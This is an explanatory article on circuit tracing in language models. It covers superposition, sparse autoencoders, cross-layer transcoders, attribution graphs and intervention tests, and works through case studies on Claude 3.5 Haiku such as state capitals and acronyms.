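# Feature circuits behind simple language-model behaviours: the evidence from circuit tracing

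## What a feature circuit is and what would count as evidence for one

A feature circuit explains how a neural network produces one of its behaviours in terms of features and the causal links between them. Features are patterns of internal activity that often match a concept a person can name. Finding such circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Since 2025, researchers have traced circuits in language models that companies offer to the public, mostly for simple behaviours such as naming a state capital, adding two numbers or finding a rhyme. They keep to simple behaviours because the work is slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words.

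### How a language model produces a word

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process for each new token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and circuit researchers mostly describe them in the terms that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in large models can run to tens of thousands of entries. That vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information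 between positions. It contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes an attention pattern: the weights that decide how much each position draws on earlier ones. An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") then processes each position by itself, using a large collection of simple units, the neurons. If x is the residual stream at one position, a pair of layers performs two additions:

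x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP layer, given x′)

After the last pair, a final step converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. A researcher can separate this sum into its terms and ask how much an early contribution affects something later, which is the basis of circuit tracing. Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the present one, so the most it can learn is which tokens often follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Predictions that depend on earlier tokens require attention layers.

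### What developers choose and what training produces

Developers choose the architecture, the training text and the training objective, which in the first and longest stage is to predict the next token. The training algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in small steps that improve the predictions. After this stage, the model only continues text. A University of New Mexico teaching page shows how two versions of one small model respond to the same question from someone overwhelmed with work. The version without further training continues the question as if it were a passage, because it hasn't been trained to recognise a conversation.

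Fine-tuning, the later stage, turns such a model into an assistant. Developers also choose which behaviours to reward at this stage. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, Anthropic researchers had a model criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, and trained it on the revisions. They then rewarded the kind of answer an AI judge preferred.

None of these choices specifies a mechanism. Developers can reward correct sums, but nobody writes the procedure the model uses to add. Developers cannot fully dictate the behaviour either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes at length the conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, but warns that the models might not always live up to it. The procedures in the weights come from training and are, in Anthropic's word, "inscrutable" to the developers.

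Correct answers reveal little about the procedure that produced them. A child who says that 36 + 59 is 95 may have carried the one, added 60 and taken one away, or known the sum by heart. An unfamiliar sum would expose a child who had memorised only a few, but a model with billions of weights could in principle store the answers for all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. More sums also can't distinguish between two methods that both give the right answers. A teacher could ask the child how she did it, but her explanation may not be accurate.

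A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or it may have repeated a sentence from its training text. Finding out which requires examining the model's internal computation.

### Why researchers look for features and not neurons

Researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. But single neurons rarely have a single meaning. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one that is active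 on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits very hard to read because, as Olah and colleagues note, a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 different connections.

The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with d neurons has only d perpendicular directions, but tracking far more than d concepts may help the model predict its training text. The layer can represent more concepts if their directions overlap slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work: only a few features are active on any one input, and the network can tolerate some interference.

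A two-dimensional example with three features, represented as arrows 120 degrees apart, shows why. When one feature is active at strength 1, the measurement along its own arrow is 1 and the measurement along each of the others is −½. A unit that ignores negative values discards the −½. When two features are active at that strength, the measurement along each of their arrows falls to ½. When all three are active, the arrows cancel out and every measurement is zero. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features as long as the features seldom occur together, and most concepts are rare enough in ordinary text to meet that condition.

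The detailed theory of superposition comes from small artificial networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the main work on it, predicts that superposition and polysemantic neurons will carry over to real models, but treats it as much less certain that the particular geometry found in the small networks will too.

Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in ways that ruled it out, going as far as letting only one neuron fire at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features. The features never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8. If the neuron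 fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the error falls to about 0.7. Training favours the lower error, so it produces the polysemantic neuron.

Researchers have therefore mostly given up on building models with clean neurons, and instead decompose the activity of ordinary ones. They assume that the activity x of a layer is approximately a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

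Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength with which that feature is active on the present input, and b is a constant. The sum has more directions than the layer has neurons, but on any input nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers find the directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the layer's activity under a penalty on the total strength of its active features. Bricken and colleagues used this method to decompose the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model and studied 4,096 of the resulting features in detail. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses the same technique.

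A feature here is a direction in a model's internal activity that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. The match is not guaranteed, because the autoencoder is trained only for accuracy and sparsity, and people label the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which they are active. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

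### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of features and the causal links between them that together produce a behaviour. The idea is older than the present method of finding features. Olah and colleagues traced circuits of neurons in InceptionV1, where detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and found circuits of attention heads. In the best-known circuit, one head marks each token with the token before it. A head in the next layer, the induction head, attends to an earlier token whose mark matches the present token and copies that earlier token, so after "A B … A" the model predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads also matter in large models, but identifies them there by their copying behaviour because the weights are much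 harder to analyse. These analyses did not extend to MLP layers, a gap that Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness of their work. Sparse autoencoders later supplied readable features, but the links between them remained hard to read because the path from one feature to the next through an MLP layer involves a huge number of neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoids this problem by training transcoders, which are wider, sparsely active substitutes for MLP layers, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With transcoders, the influence of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activation on the current input multiplied by a connection strength that is the same for all inputs.

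*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this to cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to all later layers, and to attribution graphs, which map the influences among features on a single prompt. Most of the evidence gathered with these tools concerns one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It was the company's lightweight production model when *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied it.

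Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model. Anthropic retired it from its own platforms on February 19, 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*, and much stronger models have replaced it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that training can produce a certain mechanism, but not that current models use the same one.

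### Three grades of evidence

Take the Dallas prompt again, and the hypothesis that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

The weakest evidence for the circuit is that a feature labelled "Texas" is active while the model processes the prompt. Even this depends on the label being right, which can take a lot of work to establish. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They looked at the photographs that excite the neurons most, drew artificial curves at controlled angles, and rotated images to see whether activity passed from one detector to its neighbour. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got much the same behaviour. They still could not exclude the possibility that the neurons also respond to some other, rare stimulus. Even a correct label does not show that the model uses the feature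 to reach its answer. "Texas" might be active merely because Dallas is in Texas, while the answer comes from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

An attribution graph goes further by quantifying how much "Texas" contributed to "Austin" on this prompt, and by what path. This should distinguish steps in the computation from features that are active but don't contribute to the answer. But the graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features substitute for the MLP layers, and this model may reach the same answer through a different computation from the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

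The best evidence comes from intervention, which means changing the feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. A good test also needs a control. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gave language models artificial token sequences to learn from context and switched off all their induction heads. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. Switching off an equal number of other heads, chosen at random, did little or no harm. Without that control, the drop could have been merely the effect of damaging the model. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so other components were presumably contributing.

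Switching a component off shows that the model needs it but reveals little about what it represents. Swapping it for another is more informative. If "Texas" is the middle step, replacing it with "California" should make the model answer "Sacramento", and few other hypotheses predict that error. The prediction has to come before the result, since almost any outcome can be made to fit a label chosen later. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of their interventions. Even a successful swap does not rule out a second route to the answer, because a model can both combine the two facts and have memorised the sentence.

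## How an attribution graph is built and checked

To test the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, researchers need to predict which features act on which others, and how strongly. They get these predictions from an attribution graph, which they build separately for each prompt and output token. Ameisen and colleagues published the method in March 2025. They developed it largely on 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

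One of their worked examples is the acronym of a fictional organisation. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L continues with "DAG" with 99% probability. The model can hardly have memorised this acronym, so it presumably puts the letters together from the words. Because "DAG" is a single token, the model has to produce all three letters in one step.

### Training the cross-layer transcoder

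The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a single substitute for all of the model's MLP layers. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream that the features of layer ℓ read at one token position. The activations of those features, a(ℓ), are:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

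E(ℓ) is the encoder, a matrix with one row per feature. The dot product of a row with x(ℓ) is that feature's pre-activation, which measures how far the stream points in the feature's direction. JumpReLU sets every pre-activation below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

The transcoder then estimates the output of MLP layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

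ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The decoder D(k→ℓ) holds one vector for each feature of layer k. A feature active at strength 1 adds its vector to the output of layer ℓ. In a model with 18 MLP layers, a feature of layer 3 has 16 such vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18.

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders of all layers together to minimise the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures accuracy:

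L_reconstruction = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over all layers ℓ

Here y(ℓ) is the true output of the original MLP layer, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The sparsity loss penalises the use of many features:

L_sparsity = λ Σ tanh( c · ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ) ), summed over all layers ℓ and all features i

In this formula, aᵢ(ℓ) is the activation of feature i in layer ℓ, and dᵢ(ℓ) is all its decoder vectors joined end to end. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ(ℓ) because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Its value is about 0.1 when the product inside it is 0.1, 0.995 when the product is 3, and barely higher when the product is 6. The penalty therefore roughly counts the features that are clearly active, whereas a penalty on total strength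 would also discourage strong activations. The researchers choose c, which sets how soon the curve levels off, and λ, which sets how much accuracy they will give up for sparsity.

The largest transcoder for 18L has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for active feature counts in this range because the graphs seemed readable there.

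Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time, but researchers do it once for each model and can then trace as many prompts as they like. For Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller open-weight model, in 17 hours on eight H100s.

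Neither loss depends on how the original model computes its MLP outputs, so researchers have to check separately whether the transcoder computes them the same way.

### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. It computes its own attention patterns, and its errors accumulate because a small mistake in one layer changes the input to every later layer. Even with the largest transcoder, the replacement for 18L predicts the same most likely next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, so tracing a behaviour through it would be of little use.

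To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. Then they make these changes to the replacement:

- They fix all attention patterns at the recorded values.
- They do the same for normalisation. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size, and the local replacement model always divides by the recorded number.
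- At each layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), as a constant. These constants become the error nodes of the graph.

The local replacement model matches the original model exactly on this one prompt, in its output and at every layer. This match is not evidence that the mechanism is right, because the error terms guarantee it however bad the transcoder is. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

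The freezing makes the links between features linear. In the original model, doubling a feature's activity need not double its effect on a later feature, because the extra activity may change where attention heads attend, change the number by which the model divides the stream, or push neurons in the MLP layers in between past their thresholds. In the local replacement model, a head with a frozen pattern multiplies the vectors at earlier positions by a fixed matrix and adds them up with fixed weights. Dividing by a recorded number is multiplication by a constant. There are no MLP neurons, and the error terms are fixed. Only multiplication by constants and addition lie between one feature's output and the next feature's pre-activation, so doubling the first feature's activity exactly doubles its direct contribution to the second. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold inside each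 feature.

Linearity matters because each cause's contribution to an effect is then its term in a sum. If two causes interacted, there would be several defensible ways to divide the effect between them. The graph is linear because it treats attention patterns as fixed, so it does not explain why a head attended to one word and not another.

### Edges and influence

A graph has four types of node. Embedding nodes are the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens as they enter the model. Each feature node stands for one feature active at one token position, so a feature active on five tokens appears five times. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. Output nodes are the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

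The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. The weight is virtual because it is not stored anywhere in the original model. It comes from adding up all the linear routes between the features:

w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e(t), summed over the layers ℓ from the source's layer up to the one before the target's

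The vector d(s,ℓ) is what the source feature writes to layer ℓ, and e(t) is the encoder direction of the target feature. The matrix J(ℓ→t) combines every path from layer ℓ to the target that stays in the residual stream or passes through attention heads without going through another feature. When both features are at the same token and no attention head is involved, the formula reduces to the product of activation and fixed connection strength that Dunefsky and colleagues used.

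Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 10 and a "Texas" feature sits at a later token. One attention head gives the "Dallas" position a weight of 0.5, and the vector it carries over has a dot product of 0.4 with the "Texas" encoder. For a second head, these values are 0.1 and 1. The virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, and the edge is 10 × 0.3 = 3. If the other edges into "Texas" add up to 2, its pre-activation is 5, because the incoming edges, including those from error nodes, always add up to the pre-activation.

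A single backward pass through the frozen model, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in neural networks, gives the weights of all edges into one target, so researchers do not have to list the routes one by one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same method of freezing the model, running backwards from a node, and repeating the pass for every other node. The amount of computation grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and work back only from the features that seem to matter most.

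An edge captures only direct effects, but a feature can also act through a chain of others. To measure its whole influence, the method first replaces each edge weight by its absolute value and scales the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. The matrix A holds the results, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, since the strength of a path is the product of its edges, and A³ gives the three-step paths. The indirect-influence matrix B adds them all up:

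B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and the expression on the right gives the infinite sum in one calculation.

Take a toy graph for the Dallas prompt, again with invented numbers. The output draws 0.7 of its input from "Texas" and 0.3 directly from "Dallas". "Texas" draws 0.8 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.2 from an error node. The entries of B for the output are then:

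| Source | Direct (A) | Through "Texas" (A²) | Total (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| "Dallas" | 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Error node | 0 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |

No path in this graph has three or more steps, so A³ and all higher powers are zero. The influences of "Dallas" and the error node sum to 1, because every path traced backwards ends at a prompt token or an error node. Here, 86% of the influence on the output comes from the prompt and 14% from activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues call the prompt's share the replacement score.

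The calculation uses absolute values, so a feature with high influence can work against the output. Telling whether a feature supports or opposes the output requires checking the signed edges.

### Pruning

Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, most of which have little effect on the output. The pruning algorithm ranks all nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. It then prunes the remaining edges in the same way, with a default of 98%. An edge scores highly if it carries much of the input to an influential node, so the algorithm can remove a strong edge into an unimportant feature and keep a weaker one into an important feature. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number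 of edges by a factor of 500.

The thresholds are a matter of taste, and Ameisen and colleagues call their own choice arbitrary. They show its effect on another invented acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG":

| Threshold for nodes | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
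| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of input that comes from features and prompt tokens rather than errors, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors. In the toy graph, no nodes have been pruned. The output (weight 1) gets no direct input from the error node, and "Texas" (weight 0.7) gets 0.2 of its input from that node, so the score is (1 + 0.7 × 0.8) / 1.7, or about 0.92. For the real prompt, pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lets a person read it in one sitting, but at the default setting almost a third of the weighted input is unaccounted for.

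Other researchers prune by simpler rules. Dunefsky and colleagues worked backwards from a feature and kept only the strongest few contributors at each step. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) discards every edge weaker than a fixed cut-off. Both rules are based on the size of individual contributions or paths, so they can lose a feature that matters through many weak ones. The influence matrix adds these up before anything is removed.

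### Labels and supernodes

The steps up to this point are automatic, and the nodes are only numbered. People then have to find out what the features respond to. For each feature, they read passages from a large collection of text, including those in which it is most active and some in which it is weakly active. They also look at the tokens the feature makes more likely.

Features in early layers are usually the easiest to label, because many respond to a particular word. One feature in the acronym graph is active on "digital" and related words such as "digitize", and on little else. Many features in late layers are also easy to label, because they promote a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues label one of them "say dag". It is active on a variety of tokens, but in its strongest examples the next token is always "dag", and it raises the probability of "dag" more than any other token's.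 They show passages about Aquadag, a coating for screens, and the Mesdag museum in The Hague, so the feature evidently has to do with the letters and not with acronyms.

Features in the middle layers are harder to interpret. One is active at the start of various acronyms with D as the second letter. It promotes many tokens with a D in that position, but also other tokens. Another is active on the first letter of capitalised strings that don't seem to be acronyms, and it makes acronym-like continuations less likely. The strings that activate it have nothing else obvious in common, so the label "suppresses acronyms" is tentative.

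Even a fully labelled graph has too many nodes to follow, partly because several features often have nearly the same function. In the acronym prompt, for example, three features respond to "Digital", each in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merge them into a supernode, a group they treat as one unit. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

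The edge between two supernodes is the average, over the target supernode's members, of the total input each member receives from the source supernode. The average gives more weight to members that get a larger share of their input from outside their own supernode.

How features are grouped into supernodes depends on the question. The features for "Digital" might be grouped differently for a prompt where the word's connection to computers matters. Supernodes can also include features that would look odd on their own. In a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan supernode contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player. Including it is defensible because the feature carries information about Jordan on this prompt, but grouping features this way takes a lot of judgement. This leaves researchers plenty of freedom to group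 features to fit the explanation they expect.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Graphs are much quicker to produce than to interpret. When Anthropic released its tracing tools publicly, it included graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed.

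### The acronym graph

In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three main paths lead to the output, one from each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the right place, and "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. The D and A groups feed a group that promotes "DA" followed by another letter. This group and the G group feed the "say DAG" group, which promotes the output "DAG". Each group also has a direct edge to the output, through attention heads alone. Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already has its N.

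"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mostly affects where attention heads attend, for example by helping the model skip it. The graph would not show this effect, because it is built with attention patterns frozen.

Summarising the graph as three converging paths leaves out some of the inputs to a feature. For one "say dag" feature, the largest positive inputs are the expected features for D, A, "DA" and G, with weights between 0.04 and 0.07. Error nodes are next, with weights of up to 0.04. The weight largest in magnitude is negative, at −0.153, and comes from a feature that responds to an "n" at the start of a word.

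### Constrained patching

The graph makes predictions about the original model. If the path from "Group" supplies the G, then suppressing the "Group" features should make the model omit the G and keep the rest.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so changing it in the original model by adding or subtracting its decoder vector at each one as the model runs can count the same effect twice. For example, part of what the feature writes to layer 3 may stand for something that the original model computes from the output of layer 2. Subtracting the vector at layer 2 then already changes layer 3, and subtracting another one there repeats that change. Over many layers the error could become large.

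Constrained patching avoids this with two runs. In the first, the researchers run the original model normally and record the output of every MLP layer. They then choose a layer at which the intervention ends. In the second run, each MLP layer up to that point outputs its recorded value plus the change to the feature's contribution, regardless of its input. Later MLP layers compute as usual. Attention patterns stay fixed at their first-run values in every layer.

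To suppress a supernode, Ameisen and colleagues usually set its features to the negative of their original activations. For example, they set a feature with an activation of 3 to −3, which removes twice its normal contribution. They do this because setting features to zero often has too little effect to change the output meaningfully, which they explain by saying that the features capture only part of the mechanism. This explanation is plausible, but the method pushes the model into states that it would not normally reach.

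Suppressing "Group" in this way cuts the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The most likely output becomes "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. The model drops the G but still produces D and A, as the graph predicts. However, the graph does not predict "ADA", which has D and A in the wrong positions, so the circuit that orders the letters is evidently less separable than the diagram of three paths implies.

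The other supernodes also respond largely as expected. Suppressing the features for any of the three words lowers the activation of the features for that word's letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowers the activation of the group for "DA". Suppressing the group for A, which contains only one feature, barely affects the output until the researchers set that feature to −5 times its original activation.

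The effect of an intervention should also depend on the layer where it ends. "Analytics" acts on the output mainly through groups in layer 13 and later. If the intervention ends before layer 13, these groups can respond to it, and the effect should be large. The later it ends after that, the more MLP outputs it holds at their recorded values, and the smaller the effect should be. The measurements show this pattern.

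### Which results are real tests

Some of these results were almost guaranteed by the method. Suppose feature A excites feature B in the graph. The edge from A to B measures how much A's decoder vectors add to B's pre-activation when attention patterns are frozen. Constrained patching changes the same decoder vectors, keeps the attention patterns frozen and measures B. The predicted change in B is guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream, and nearly guaranteed for other choices of layer. The experiment repeats the calculation behind the edge, so it would give the same answer even if the transcoder had nothing to do with how the model works.

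The effects of B on C and on the output are different, because the original model's MLP layers lie between B and C and run freely once the intervention has ended. These layers contain the model's own neurons, not transcoder features. If the model does not use the direction labelled B, they will not pass the change on, and C and the output will not respond as predicted. The layers might also compensate for the change.

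In the acronym example, then, the D features are expected to fall when the researchers suppress "Digital". The fall in the "DA" group is also partly automatic, because "Digital" has direct edges to it as well as a path through the D features. The change in the output is much stronger evidence. A direct edge to the output can account for some of the drop in "DAG", but any of the MLP layers after the intervention could have counteracted it, and the letter that disappeared was the expected one.

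The Michael Jordan prompt tests a different structure. 18L completes it with "basketball" with 65% probability. In the graph, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball. If the paths are parallel, suppressing one should lower the output but have little effect on the other. Ameisen and colleagues found this for both the "sport" and the "Michael Jordan" feature groups. Suppressing the basketball group, in the middle of the second path, also had a large effect on the output.

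In these tests, the researchers change whole groups of features at once, and for each group they report the result for the choice of layers that suppresses the output most. The direction of an effect is therefore more informative than its size.

Iterative patching instead recomputes the features at every layer of the intervention, so a change to A can alter B, and B can alter C, before the intervention ends. This captures more of a feature's total effect, but it uses the transcoder to compute these changes. The transcoder's errors build up at each step, so iterative patching is a less precise check on a given edge. The difference matters for studies of open-weight models because *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library that implements the tracing method for models of up to 14 billion parameters, uses iterative patching by default.

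### Other kinds of replacement

The rest of the method does not depend on cross-layer transcoders, and many researchers use per-layer transcoders instead. Their features write only to the MLP layer they approximate, so only the last term of the decoder equation, D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ), remains. Per-layer transcoders have far fewer decoder weights and are easier to train. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses them for Gemma-3-4b-it, an open-weight model that accepts images as well as text.

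Graphs built with per-layer transcoders are longer than those built with a cross-layer one, because models often repeat or amplify the same information across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which 18L completes with "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces this chain with features in the first layer that write to all the later ones. For a capital analogy of this kind, the average path from prompt to output has 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. Long chains are also fragile, since one missing feature can break them. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", the two graphs have almost the same completeness score (0.78 per-layer and 0.80 cross-layer). But the replacement score, which counts only paths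 that are free of errors from end to end, is 0.37 for the per-layer graph and 0.61 for the cross-layer one.

The shorter graph may be less accurate. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of these steps. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph is simpler because it misdescribes the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but still prefer cross-layer transcoders, which in their comparisons perform as well or better for the same amount of training compute.

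Weakly causal crosscoders are another option. Their features also read the residual stream at one layer, but they reconstruct the stream at that layer and later ones instead of the MLP outputs. This suits studies of what a model represents at each stage. It is less convenient for tracing because the original MLP layers still lie between features in successive layers, so the resulting graphs lack the exact linear edges of a transcoder graph.

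## Single-prompt studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku: capitals, antonyms, familiar names and rhymes

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four of them cover simple behaviours: naming a capital, giving the opposite of a word, declining to answer a question about an unfamiliar person, and finding a rhyme. Constrained patching guarantees some of the changes in intermediate features, so changes in the model's output are the most important results here.

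### Capitals

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at 98% probability. Lindsey and colleagues sorted the main features in the graph into six groups. Three groups respond to the prompt words "capital", "state" and "Dallas". The "capital" group includes a feature that is also active on the Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian words for a capital city. A fourth group, "Texas", contains features for subjects connected with the state, such as its law and government, but none specific to Dallas or Austin. The other two groups promote outputs. The "say a capital" features raise the probability of many capitals, while the "say Austin" features raise the probability of "Austin" in particular. One "say Austin" feature is active on passages about landmarks in central Texas and is in the group only because it promotes "Austin" more than any other token.

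In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from "state". Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both raise the probability of "Austin", partly through direct edges to the output and partly through "say Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph has an edge straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which is what a memorised association would look like.

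To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the groups one at a time, setting each to −2 times its normal activation. When they suppressed "Dallas", the most likely outputs were "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%). The model still produced a state capital, but it no longer had the information about which state's capital to give. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that are not capitals, most often "Texas".

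They then replaced the middle step. They built a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, found the features for California in it, and switched these on in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features. They did the same with four other places:

| Features that replaced "Texas" | Prompt they came from | Strength | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | the state containing Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
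| Georgia | the state containing Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | the province containing Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | the country containing Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | the empire containing Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The prompt still mentions Dallas in all five cases, so a memorised sentence about Dallas could not produce these answers. They are what we would expect if a later step retrieves the capital of whatever place the middle features represent. This step evidently works for a province, a country and a vanished empire as well as for US states. However, the last three swaps needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. At eight times normal strength, it is also less certain that the model is working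 as usual.

The swaps are less informative about the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The "Dallas" features stayed active during the California swap, yet the probability of "Austin" fell to 3% or less, so the shortcut is too weak to keep "Austin" likely when there is a strong signal for another state. But the experiment also drives the "Texas" features well below zero, which itself makes "Austin" less likely. How much the shortcut contributes on the unaltered prompt remains unknown.

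Another puzzle is a late-layer feature that is active when "Austin" is likely to come next but makes "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know why they are so common or why they are prominent only in late layers.

### Antonyms

The next study compares three prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model answers "large", "grand" and the Chinese word for "big". It could do this with a separate store of opposites for each language, or with one shared mechanism and a final step that picks the language.

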